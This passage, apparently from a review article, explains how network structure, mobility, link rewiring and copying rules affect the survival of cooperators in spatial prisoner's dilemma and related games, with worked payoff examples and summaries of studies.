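Vukov and colleagues tested the conjecture on two kinds of random graph with four neighbours per player, using up to four million players. On the first, which had almost no short loops, the threshold peaked near K = 0.37 and fell to 1 at both extremes of noise, as on the square lattice. The second consisted of randomly connected triangles, with each player in two of them. There the threshold fell steadily as noise increased, as on the Kagome lattice.

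At low noise, the random graph of triangles had a higher threshold than the graph without short loops, the square lattice or the Kagome lattice. Above K of about 0.4, the graph without short loops did best. Loops longer than a triangle therefore seem to harm cooperators at any noise level. Vukov and colleagues explain that when a growing group of cooperators branches, a defector between two branches can exploit both and blocks further growth. This happens often on a lattice, where branches soon meet again. The explanation also fits Hauert and Szabó's finding that cooperators in the donation game did better on a random graph than on a square lattice.

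*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) provides an independent check of the conjecture by comparing seven types of neighbourhood in a "focal" public goods game, in which each player earns only from the group centred on itself. When r/G, the multiplier divided by the number of group members, is between 1/2 and 1, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours, just as in the weak prisoner's dilemma for T between 1 and 3/2. In this range, at K = 0.001, cooperators died out on the square lattice and survived on the Kagome lattice, as the conjecture predicts.

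However, a few cooperators also survived on the honeycomb lattice, where Szabó and colleagues had reported that cooperators died out. The survivors were in clusters left over from the random start that could neither grow nor be invaded. The results probably differ because such clusters last indefinitely if players never make mistakes, but even rare mistakes eventually break them up.

The advantage of triangles also depends on the game. In the usual public goods game, players also earn from their neighbours' groups, so their incomes depend on players two steps away. With r/G = 0.8 and K = 0.001, Flores and colleagues found that about 54% of players cooperated on the square lattice but only 22% on the Kagome lattice. Small clusters still did better on the Kagome lattice, where cooperators survived even when only 10% of players cooperated at the start, whereas on the square lattice they died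 out.

The copying rule also matters. Under copy-the-best, most players on Segovia-Martin's random graph cooperated at low temptations, although the graph had almost no triangles and there was no noise. The conjecture is therefore best read as a claim about pairwise copying in games between neighbours, and even that narrower claim rests on evidence from fairly few networks.

### More neighbours

With more neighbours, a cooperator and the defector next to it have more of their neighbours in common, so their incomes become more alike. In the table below, a straight border separates cooperators from defectors, and each player meets everyone in a square centred on itself, except in the first row, which is the ordinary four-neighbour lattice. The last column gives the chance that the defector at the border copies the cooperator facing it, with T = 1.05 and K = 0.1. The copying formula uses income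 per neighbour, as in Szabó and Szolnoki's model.

| Neighbours | Cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Defector's cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns more if T is below | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 99% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 91% |
| 24 | 14 | 10 | 1.40 | 81% |
| 48 | 27 | 21 | 1.29 | 74% |
| 440 | 230 | 210 | 1.10 | 55% |

If the square neighbourhood reaches k sites in each direction, the limit on T is 1 + 2/(2k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. In the donation game, the cooperator earns more only if the benefit is over 2(k + 1) times the cost, which is four times with 8 neighbours, six times with 24 and eight times with 48. When all players are neighbours, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of players, and the population is well mixed.

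Szabó and Szolnoki simulated the first three cases at the same T and K. Cooperators were most common with 8 neighbours and died out with 24. Going from 4 to 8 neighbours weakens cooperators along a straight edge but also creates overlapping triangles, which they give as the reason for the improvement. Going from 8 to 24 adds more overlap, but the 8-neighbour lattice already has overlapping triangles throughout.

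Flores and colleagues report that more neighbours help cooperators on two-dimensional lattices, but they compare lattices at the same r/G, so a larger group gets a proportionally larger multiplier. At the same r, larger neighbourhoods did worse in the focal game. Flores and colleagues also note earlier evidence that the benefit of larger groups ends once interactions reach so far that the population is close to well mixed.

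### Empty sites

Empty sites leave some players with fewer neighbours than others. Vainstein and Arenzon found in *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games* (2001) that leaving some sites permanently empty can raise the share of cooperators, because the empty sites hold the borders between cooperators and defectors in place.

On a four-neighbour lattice with copy-the-best and T = 1.4, an empty site can stop defectors from spreading. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2, more than any cooperator can, so all three copy it. If one of those three sites is empty, the defector earns only 2.8. A cooperator next to it then keeps cooperating if it has a cooperating neighbour that earns 3 or 4.

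When too many sites are empty, cooperators don't have enough partners. In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (2007), Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon used the same payoffs and copying rule on a 100 × 100 lattice. Without movement, 52% of players cooperated when 90% of sites were occupied, but only about 20% did when 70% were occupied.

### Random movement

Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon then let players move. In each round, everyone played, copied the best neighbour and then tried to step to a random adjacent site. If the site was empty, the step succeeded with probability m.

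With 70% of sites occupied, a small amount of movement raised cooperation well above the 20% seen without movement, but cooperators died out when m exceeded about 0.33. With 90% occupied, cooperators survived at every value of m, but their share fell as m rose. On sparsely occupied lattices, any movement eliminated cooperators, because defectors could reach small groups of them that had survived only because they were isolated.

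Movement can both hinder and help cooperation. According to *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008), movement mixes the population and can make clusters "evaporate", but it also reduces local competition. Defectors who wander into a large cluster may also copy the cooperators there. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) reports that this can raise cooperation unless movement is very fast or players are very sparse. Cooperators also often took over completely in Vainstein's 2014 model of slow-moving disks.

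The rule that slow movement helps cooperators and fast movement harms them depends on the order of steps in each round. Vainstein and colleagues also ran their lattice model with the last two steps reversed, so that players moved after playing but before copying. With only 24% of sites occupied, the population went from all defectors to all cooperators as m increased. In one example, two cooperators took over a population of defectors, and faster movement made this more likely. This is probably because a cooperator brings the income from its old site to the new one, where isolated defectors who have just earned nothing copy the cooperator. This cannot happen in the original order, because players compare incomes before anyone moves.

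In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) let players choose whether to move. Each player kept a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually took the action with the highest estimate. When players chose between copying their best neighbour and trying to move, with T = 1.4, cooperators died out at most densities and speeds. They did best when movement was slow and about 59% of sites were occupied, roughly the density at which occupied sites first form a connected path across the lattice. The players who chose to move were mostly defectors. When attempts to move usually succeeded, these defectors invaded and destroyed groups of cooperators.

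Mangold and colleagues then added a third action, staying put and keeping the same strategy. With this option, cooperators survived at lower densities, where they had previously died out. Cooperators who chose it often surrounded cooperators who copied their best neighbour, which kept the copiers from meeting and copying defectors. This protection is not possible in the standard model, where players cannot choose not to copy.

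### Moving towards better payoffs

If players can choose where to go, movement can protect clusters even when it is frequent. *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (Helbing and Yu, 2009) models players on a 49 × 49 lattice with half the sites empty. Before copying its best neighbour, a player worked out what it would earn at each empty site up to five steps away, including diagonally, and moved to the best one if it would earn more there. The payoffs were T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

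Helbing and Yu also made conditions hard for cooperators by having players ignore their neighbours in 5% of updates and choose a strategy at random, with a 95% chance of defecting. When players could copy their neighbours but not move, almost all of them ended up defecting. Movement without copying did not help either. When players could do both, cooperators formed lasting clusters with a few defectors at the edges.

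Helbing and Yu placed one defector at the centre of a round cluster of 480 cooperators. Without movement, defection spread to the cluster's edge. With movement, it spread at first, but cooperators within reach of empty space left and regrouped elsewhere. Defectors lost income as some neighbours copied them and others left. The cluster split into smaller ones with the defectors on the outside, where many copied cooperators who earned more.

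Defectors also look for sites next to cooperators, but cooperators have no reason to stay near defectors, because a cooperator gains 1 from a cooperating neighbour and nothing from a defecting one. When a site opens up inside a cluster, most of the players close enough to take it are cooperators.

Helbing and Yu found that cooperation could spread even when all players began as defectors. Each round, they moved 5% of players to random sites, and random strategy changes turned about 0.25% of defectors into cooperators but about 5% of cooperators into defectors. In one run, defectors dominated for almost 20,000 rounds before a few cooperators happened to appear next to each other. Cooperators then quickly became the majority. They eventually did so in all 50 runs. When the rate of random changes and moves was 10% or 20% instead of 5%, this often took fewer than 200 rounds.

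Noise can also help cooperation once clusters exist. Yu and Helbing (2009), in *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents*, found that without noise, players soon settle into a pattern in which nobody can improve their position, although better patterns exist. When Yu and Helbing made 2% of players swap places with a neighbouring site in each round, more players cooperated than without noise. Cooperation remained high even when 10% of players swapped.

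These results depend on players knowing, without giving up any payoff, what they would earn at dozens of sites they have never visited. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) considered this assumption too strong and dropped it in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. In their donation game, a cooperator who had just met a defector moved to a random empty site within range. Cooperators still took over at many cost-to-benefit ratios if players had enough rounds to regroup before copying each other. Cooperators did best when players moved only a single step, but they could succeed even when players moved anywhere on the lattice.

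The rules still favour cooperators, because after a cooperator and a defector meet, only the cooperator may leave and the defector cannot follow. The model shows that players don't need foresight, but it doesn't show that cooperators could escape defectors who were equally free to move.

Cooperators can also gain nothing by leaving too readily. Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, studied a snowdrift game in which players live in patches and cooperators leave after several bad encounters in a row. With two patches and a limit of three encounters, movement had no effect until its rate passed 7.56, above which one patch became a refuge where cooperators were the majority. If cooperators left after a single bad encounter, all patches became alike and no refuge formed, however high the movement rate.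 Cooperators that tolerated more bad encounters before leaving formed refuges at lower movement rates.

*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a public goods game on a network of 1,000 patches. Without movement, defectors outnumbered cooperators in every patch. When cooperators and defectors moved differently, cooperators became the majority in some of the better-connected patches. Cooperation may also need a changing environment. In *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability* (2025), players moved in search of resources. Cooperation failed if the environment stayed the same, however mobile the players were, or if the movement rate was below about 0.2.

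### Cutting links instead of leaving

A player that moves away from a defector also leaves its cooperating neighbours behind. It can keep them by cutting only its link to the defector. For example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 in the weak game. If half the population cooperates, replacing the defector with a random partner raises the cooperator's expected payoff to 3.5, while moving to a random site with four neighbours lowers it to 2.

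*Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) compares two responses to neighbouring defectors. Some players moved to a random empty site, with a probability that rose with the number of defectors around them. Others cut a link to a defector and formed a new one with a player drawn at random from the population. Cooperators died out when everyone moved, but when everyone rewired they survived and sometimes took over, unless the population was too sparse.

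A mixture of movement and rewiring did best, and often led to full cooperation even when the temptation to defect was fairly high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some movement helps by introducing players to new partners, while rewiring preserves the groups that cooperators have formed. Rewiring also gives some players many more links than others, so part of its advantage may come from this inequality and not from avoiding defectors.

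## How much depends on the rule for copying

A full lattice has no spare sites, so a strategy can spread only by replacing a neighbour's strategy. Cooperators in a cluster therefore compete for sites with the same players they help. Biologists showed in 1992 that this competition can completely cancel the benefit of helping. Whether it does on a lattice depends on the copying rule, because the rule determines which players compete for a site.

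### Helping relatives who are also rivals

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, analysed a simple case in which the two effects cancel exactly. The population consists of infinitely many patches with N breeding females on each, and every generation goes through the same stages:

1. Each altruistic female gives up c offspring and adds b offspring to her patch. The N females share this gain equally, and she gets a share too.
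2. The mothers die. Each daughter stays on her patch with probability s and otherwise leaves for a distant one.
3. The daughters on each patch, natives and immigrants alike, compete for its N breeding places.

Taylor assumed that b and c are small compared with a female's normal number of offspring. The calculation counts every daughter that one altruistic act adds or removes, and weights each by her relatedness to the altruist. Let R be the average relatedness between a female and the young born on her patch. If daughters are exact copies of their mothers, altruism spreads when

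−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0

The first two terms are the altruist's own loss and the patch's gain, and the third is the loss from crowding. A proportion s of the b − c extra daughters stay and displace others, and a proportion s of those displaced were also born on the patch.

R depends on dispersal as well, and Taylor's equations give R = 1/[N − (N − 1)s²]. With four females per patch, R is 0.25 if every daughter leaves and 0.64 if 90% stay, but b must exceed 4c in both cases. The condition is b/N > c for any patch size and dispersal rate. Since b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, she must gain from the act herself. In the donation game, a cooperator gets none of the benefit it gives, so if the same cancellation applied on a lattice, selection would never favour cooperation.

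Taylor was explaining a 1992 simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin in which females bred on a grid, interacted with their neighbours and had offspring that could settle nearby. There too, altruism spread only if it gave the altruist a net benefit, however far the offspring moved. According to Taylor, low dispersal surrounds altruists with relatives but also keeps a successful neighbourhood's extra offspring from spreading elsewhere. In a companion paper, Taylor (1992) traces this objection to work by J. B. S. Haldane in 1924 and cites William Hamilton's warning in 1971 that a population without long-range migration or "elastic expansion from vigorous areas" works against altruism.

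Hamilton's remark concerns one assumption behind the cancellation, that total population size is fixed. Grafen and Archetti (2008) call the populations in this branch of theory inelastic for this reason, and homogeneous because all individuals are equivalent. If a group of altruists can expand into empty space, its extra offspring need not displace relatives.

The timing of the help matters too. Taylor considered a version in which offspring help each other just before they disperse. The condition is still b/N > c, but now all the offspring on the patch share the benefit. With four mothers and ten offspring each, altruism spreads once b exceeds 4c, although at that threshold a helper gets back only a tenth of its cost.

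*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) argues that whether altruism can evolve depends on how closely altruists are related to those they help, compared with those they compete against. A lattice can therefore support cooperation if the neighbours a player helps are more likely to share its strategy than the rivals it competes with.

### Competing for a vacated site

Mathematicians can calculate this exactly when selection is weak. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) gave each player a fitness of 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero. A small w means that the game is only one of many things affecting a player's success. Strategies then spread almost at random until one has taken over the whole population.

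As before, selection favours cooperation if the game raises a lone cooperator's fixation probability, its chance of taking over a population of N players, above 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues also require the game to lower a lone defector's fixation probability below 1/N.

Their main model uses death-birth updating. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness. In social terms, a random player drops its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring neighbours who earn more and ignoring its own payoff.

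Suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for the site, and each player has k neighbours. Any benefit that the previous occupant gave went to both of them, so it cancels out. That leaves k − 1 other neighbours each. Write q(C|C) for the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q(C|D) for the probability that a defector's neighbour does. The two competitors earn

cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc

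defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D)

Random copying produces some clustering by itself, because neighbours have often inherited their strategy from the same player. Under weak selection, this local pattern settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much. Using pair approximation, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that

(k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)] = 1

On average, then, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. Its lead in payoff is b − kc, and selection favours cooperation if

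b/c > k

With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, q(C|C) is 2/3 and q(C|D) is 1/3. A competing cooperator therefore has an average of two cooperators among its three other neighbours, and a competing defector has one. At c = 1 and b = 5, the cooperator earns 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and the defector earns 5. At b = 3, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3. Changing the share of cooperators changes both incomes by the same amount.

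Even when selection favours cooperation, a lone cooperator's strategy nearly always disappears. With 100 players, k = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.001, Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula gives a lone cooperator a fixation probability of about 1.05% at b = 5 and 0.95% at b = 3, compared with 1% if the game had no effect.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulation runs for each setting, on networks of 100 and 500 players. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the ratio needed was closer to k in the larger networks. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later proved that the rule is exact in the limit of a large population for every network in which all players have k neighbours. This includes lattices, even though pair approximation ignores their loops and badly overestimated cooperation on the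 square lattice under stronger selection.

### When neighbours compete directly

Under birth-death updating, a player first reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. At a border, a cooperator now competes with the defector right next to it. The cooperator still has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, but only the cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to help its neighbours.

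The table gives average incomes for k = 4 and c = 1 when half the population cooperates. The averages for death-birth updating exclude the vacated site.

| b | Cooperator | Rival defector, death-birth | Rival defector, birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 36 | 20 | 40 |

In the last column, the defector earns 4 more than the cooperator however large the benefit is. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) extends this result to all networks in which each player's links have the same total weight, and explains that it holds because helping a neighbour raises the chance that the neighbour will replace the helper. Taylor found the same problem on patches.

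Pairwise comparison, the rule used in most of the lattice simulations, also compares a player with an immediate neighbour. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, point out that under this rule and weak selection, defectors win every prisoner's dilemma on a large random network, as they would in a well-mixed population.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied imitation updating, in which a player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness. Because the player's own payoff now counts, defectors at a border, who tend to earn more than the cooperators there, are more likely to keep their strategy. The required ratio of benefit to cost therefore rises from k to k + 2. On the four-neighbour lattice, the benefit must exceed six times the cost.

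In *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) continuously varied the weight given to the player's own payoff. Under weak selection, any increase in this weight made cooperation harder, and above a threshold no benefit was large enough to support it.

| Rule | Who competes for the site | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | The neighbours of the player who died | b/c > k |
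| Imitation | The player and its neighbours | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | Two adjacent players | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | Two adjacent players | Never |

The conditions in the table apply to large populations under weak selection. In a well-mixed population, the choice between death-birth, imitation and birth-death updating hardly matters.

### The general result for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for death-birth updating that doesn't require players to have equal numbers of neighbours. It relies on tracing strategies backwards. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on. This line of descent is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, the players have a common ancestor and thus the same strategy. The longer the walks take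 to meet on average, the longer the two players are expected to have different strategies.

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Under weak selection, the required ratio is

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

A cooperator competes for a vacated site with the other neighbours of the player who left it, and these rivals are two steps away from the cooperator. The time t₂ measures how much more often the cooperator pays the cost than such a rival does. The difference t₃ − t₁ measures how much more often a given neighbour of the cooperator also cooperates than a given neighbour of the rival does.

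On a 10 × 10 four-neighbour lattice with joined edges, the equations give t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122, so the benefit must be at least 98/23, or 4.26, times the cost. On a 100 × 100 lattice the minimum ratio is 4.002, very close to k. If the rival is one step away instead, as in birth-death updating, the condition becomes b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁. Since t₂ − t₁ is −1, no benefit is large enough to satisfy it.

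If t₃ is no longer than t₁, selection cannot favour cooperation under death-birth either. On a star, where one hub is linked to many leaves, a random walk alternates between hub and leaf, so a walk of three steps is equivalent to a walk of one, and selection cannot favour cooperation at any ratio. But if the hubs of two large stars are joined, selection favours cooperation when the ratio exceeds 2.5.

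Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation was possible at a high enough ratio on 71% of them, and the ratio always had to exceed the average number of neighbours. But thresholds differed a lot between networks with the same average. Cooperation did best where players had strong ties in pairs. If each player in a large population has three ordinary links and one that counts ten times as much, the threshold is 1.64 instead of 4. The heavier link makes a player who receives help more likely to return it.

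The formula is exact only for weak selection, but simulations agreed closely with it when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. Allen and colleagues chose this value because researchers had measured a reduction in fitness of that size for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

### Stronger selection

Weak selection never favours cooperation under pairwise comparison, yet cooperators persisted under that rule in the simulations of Szabó and Tőke and of Hauert and Szabó. These results are compatible because they apply to different conditions. In Hauert and Szabó's donation game, for example, K was 0.1 and cooperators persisted only when the benefit was at least about 48 times the cost.

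When selection is weak, random copying determines the shapes of clusters. Stronger selection changes those shapes by removing scattered cooperators, who earn little, and repairing straight edges, where cooperators earn the most compared with the defectors they face. In the donation game on the four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator at a straight edge earns 3b − 4c and the defector facing it earns b, so the cooperator earns more whenever b > 2c. This advantage does not show up in an average over randomly formed borders.

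When noise is low, the copying formula also becomes less sensitive to large payoff differences. Suppose a cooperator leads by 1 in two comparisons and trails by 3 in another. Under weak selection, only the average lead counts, so defectors gain from these comparisons. At K = 0.1, the cooperator almost certainly wins two of the three.

Cooperators can also succeed under birth-death competition. Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013), in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*, used a donation game in which a player replaces each neighbour of the opposite strategy at a rate proportional to its own fitness, which amounts to birth-death updating. With the benefit b set to 1, payoffs were large enough to change fitness substantially. On the square lattice without movement, cooperators took over when the cost c was below 0.163, meaning the benefit was more than about six times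 the cost.

In their model, unlike the standard one, fitness reflects a player's average payoff over its whole life. A cooperator that has spent a long time inside a cluster therefore still benefits from its past payoffs when defectors reach it. When only the most recent payoff counted, cooperators always died out on a line but could survive on the square lattice. Replacement rates there are proportional to fitness, so the flattening of the copying formula cannot be the cause, and the shape of the borders is the likely explanation.

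Weak-selection theory and lattice simulations also measure different outcomes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a 100 × 100 lattice under death-birth updating and the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.7. With a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern looked like random drift and one strategy soon took over. With a strength of 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted at a fluctuating level. A fixation probability describes the first population well but doesn't give the share of cooperators in the second.

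### What the mathematics covers

According to Wang and colleagues' October 2026 review, exact results now exist for weak selection on any network and from any starting pattern. Researchers have extended the method to games with more than two players, to several linked networks and to networks that change over time. For each new copying rule, they derive a condition in terms of meeting times, insert the game's payoffs, and then solve the equations for a particular network.

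Pair approximation gives simpler formulas, but they are derived by assuming that the population is infinite, that everyone has the same number of neighbours and that the network has no triangles. In the public goods game, the exact condition depends on how many triangles the network contains, and pair approximation leaves this out.

The exact method is computationally demanding on irregular networks because it requires a meeting time for every pair of players. Wang and colleagues estimate that a population of about 1,000 exceeds a laptop's memory, and the largest population they found in the literature had about 5,000 players. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players. Regular lattices avoid the problem because their symmetry reduces the answer to a short formula.

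For stronger selection, the time an exact calculation takes grows exponentially, except on special networks such as stars. Versions of pair approximation cover this case, but only inexactly. Current theory also describes local arrangements of players but not large patterns that develop over time, such as clusters that wander, split and merge. Simulations therefore remain the main evidence for the survival of cooperators on an ordinary lattice with low noise.

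### Copying one at a time

The earliest dispute about copying rules was over timing. In Nowak and May's model, all players copied at the same moment. In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that most social and biological systems have no common clock to synchronize copying.

Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, with self-play and a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. When all players copied at the same time, they got the same changing, symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When players copied one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds, and the same happened from any starting arrangement that included at least one defector.

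Payoffs at a flat edge probably explain the collapse. Suppose T = 1.9, which is within the range where Nowak and May saw constant change. On the eight-neighbour lattice with self-play, cooperators in the front row earn 6 and the defectors facing them earn 5.7. If all players copy at once, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of it then touch four cooperators and earn 7.6, while their highest-earning cooperating neighbours earn 7. Both defectors therefore stay as they are, and the new cooperator copies one of them on its next turn.

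A flat edge can therefore advance one player at a time only if 4T is below 7, which lowers the limit on T from 2 to 7/4. At T = 1.9, defectors in recesses still gain ground, since those with five cooperating neighbours earn 9.5 and no cooperator can earn more than 9. Cooperators can't make up these losses along flat edges, because T is above 7/4.

Huberman and Glance also tried a version in which players copied one at a time but used out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more players cooperated. This fits the same explanation, because a defector beside a newcomer still compares itself using its old, lower score for a while.

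In a 1994 reply, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May argued that space benefits cooperators under a wide variety of conditions, and later studies mostly agreed that Huberman and Glance had found a special case, as Roca and colleagues recount. Roca and colleagues compared the two kinds of timing for many games and copying rules. With noisy rules that compare payoffs, the results were almost the same. Under copy-the-best, the results differed mainly in a limited set of games with a high T and an S between zero and about 0.3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this set, but they left self-play out of their own simulations, so their values of T are not directly comparable with Huberman and Glance's.

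The objection is correct about the changing patterns and the steady share of 0.318, which depend on simultaneous copying. It doesn't apply to the later lattice studies with pairwise copying, because players there switch one at a time.

### How far the results depend on the rule

Timing mattered much less than the choice of rule. Roca and colleagues fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, on lattices and random networks with four, six and eight neighbours per player.

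In the prisoner's dilemma, only the copy-the-best rule raised cooperation substantially, and it did so most on the lattices with six or eight neighbours, which contain triangles. With noisy rules, the benefit practically disappeared. Roca and colleagues conclude that lattices' support for cooperation in this game is not robust.

This conclusion is fair for prisoner's dilemmas in general, but it partly reflects the range of payoffs over which Roca and colleagues averaged. Most of their games are much harsher than those in which other researchers found cooperators. Fu and colleagues used one of the same noisy rules on the eight-neighbour lattice, and cooperators survived in the donation game up to a cost of about 0.15 times the benefit. Scaled so that R = 1, this limit is T = 1.18 and S = −0.18, whereas the range Roca and colleagues used extends to T = 2 and S = −1. On the four-neighbour lattice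 with K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survived up to T = 1.021, which lies between the first two values of T that Roca and colleagues tried in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators can survive under noisy copying, but only in games where the temptation and the loss from being exploited are both small.

The effect of a lattice in the snowdrift game also depends on the copying rule. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice often reduces cooperation, but Killingback and Doebeli had found the opposite in 1996. Roca and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the studies' different copying rules. The 1996 study used copy-the-best, while players in the 2004 study copied better-earning neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) likewise finds that the effect of a lattice changes little between the two games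 if the copying rule stays the same. The thin branches of cooperators described earlier therefore depend on both the snowdrift payoffs and the copying rule.

Lattices supported cooperation most reliably in the stag hunt, where T is below 1 and S is below zero, so a player does best by matching the other player's move. Cooperating is therefore the better move only with a partner who also cooperates, and a cluster provides such partners. On lattices with triangles, cooperation can then spread through the whole population even under noisy copying.

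Roca and colleagues also criticise Hauert's 2002 simulations, which suggested that the effects of a lattice hardly depend on the rule. Hauert ran them for only 48 rounds, but Roca and colleagues found that on lattices of that size, noisy copying needs well over 1,000 rounds to settle. Hauert's figures for noisy rules are therefore unreliable, but copy-the-best settles much faster. For that rule with eight neighbours, Roca and colleagues confirmed that the growth of a 3 × 3 block predicts the outcome for the population. With noisy copying, the outcome in the stag hunt also depended on how many players cooperated at the start, so no single block could predict it.

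## Well-connected players

A defector loses T each time a cooperating neighbour copies it. On the four-neighbour lattice it can lose at most 4T, but many networks contain hubs, a few players with far more links than the rest. When its neighbours copy it, a hub's payoff can fall much further if it defects, or rise much further if it cooperates.

### A star with 20 outer players

Take one hub linked to 20 outer players who have no other links. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, the hub's income depends on how many of them cooperate:

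| Outer players who cooperate | Defecting hub earns | Cooperating hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defecting hub loses income as the outer players copy it. With 20 cooperators around it, it earns 20T, or 30, while each of them earns nothing. They switch to defection one after another, and the hub's income falls by 1.5 each time until it also earns nothing. A cooperating hub gains income as defectors copy it. If ten outer players cooperate, the hub earns 10 and the ten defectors earn 1.5 each, so the defectors copy the hub and its income rises to 20. At least two outer players must cooperate at the start, because a hub with only one cooperating partner earns 1, less than the 1.5 each defector earns.

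In a single star, a defecting hub's loss of income does not help cooperators. The hub earns more than its cooperating neighbours while any remain, and once they are gone it has no cooperator to copy. Its low income matters only if it is also linked to a cooperator outside the star who earns more.

### Adding a second hub

Suppose a link joins the hubs of two such stars. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and half of each hub's outer players cooperate. The cooperating hub earns 10 and the defecting hub earns 16.5, including 1.5 from the cooperating hub, so the defector does better at first.

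Under pairwise copying, an outer player always compares itself with its hub, while a hub compares itself with the other hub in only one of 21 comparisons. The outer players therefore usually copy their hub's strategy before either hub changes. Once five outer players on each side have switched, the cooperating hub earns 15 and the defecting hub earns 9.

If the defecting hub now copies the cooperating hub, it earns 6 from the other hub and five outer players. Its 15 defecting outer players earn only 1.5 each, so they copy it and cooperate too. Both hubs then earn 21.

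Cooperation can also fail if events happen in the wrong order. The cooperating hub may copy its defecting rival too early. Or the defecting hub may switch to cooperating only after all ten of its cooperating outer players have copied its defection. The hub then earns 1, from the other hub, while each outer player earns 1.5 by exploiting it, so it will probably copy one of them and go back to defecting. A single remaining cooperator, or a link to another cooperating hub, would raise its income to 2, more than the outer players earn.

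### Scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, the share of players with k links falls roughly as k^−γ, usually with γ between 2 and 3. Most players have few links and a few have very many. A lower γ means that links are distributed more unequally.

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that such networks support far more cooperation than regular ones. Szabó and Szolnoki attribute this to the same process as in the two stars. Neighbours copy the hubs, which raises the income of cooperating hubs and lowers that of defecting ones. Linked hubs can then copy the more successful strategy. They add that the process cannot help cooperators if the hubs are not linked to each other.

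In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated 10,000 players. They added up each player's payoffs over all its games and varied T up to 2 and S from −1 to 1. When every player was linked to every other, defectors took over in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators survived for some values of T and S on networks with mildly unequal numbers of links, and for a larger set of values on scale-free networks with randomly drawn links.

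Cooperators did best on scale-free networks built with the Barabási–Albert model, in which players join one at a time and prefer to link to those who already have many links. There they dominated at every T up to 2, provided S was not too far below zero. The two kinds of scale-free network had the same distribution of links. In the Barabási–Albert model, however, the oldest players become the hubs and are mostly linked to each other. Santos and colleagues argue that long-range links keep compact clusters from forming, but that links between hubs partly restore them, at least among the best-connected players. (An experiment with people on a network with hubs did not find this advantage.)

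### What it costs a hub to cooperate

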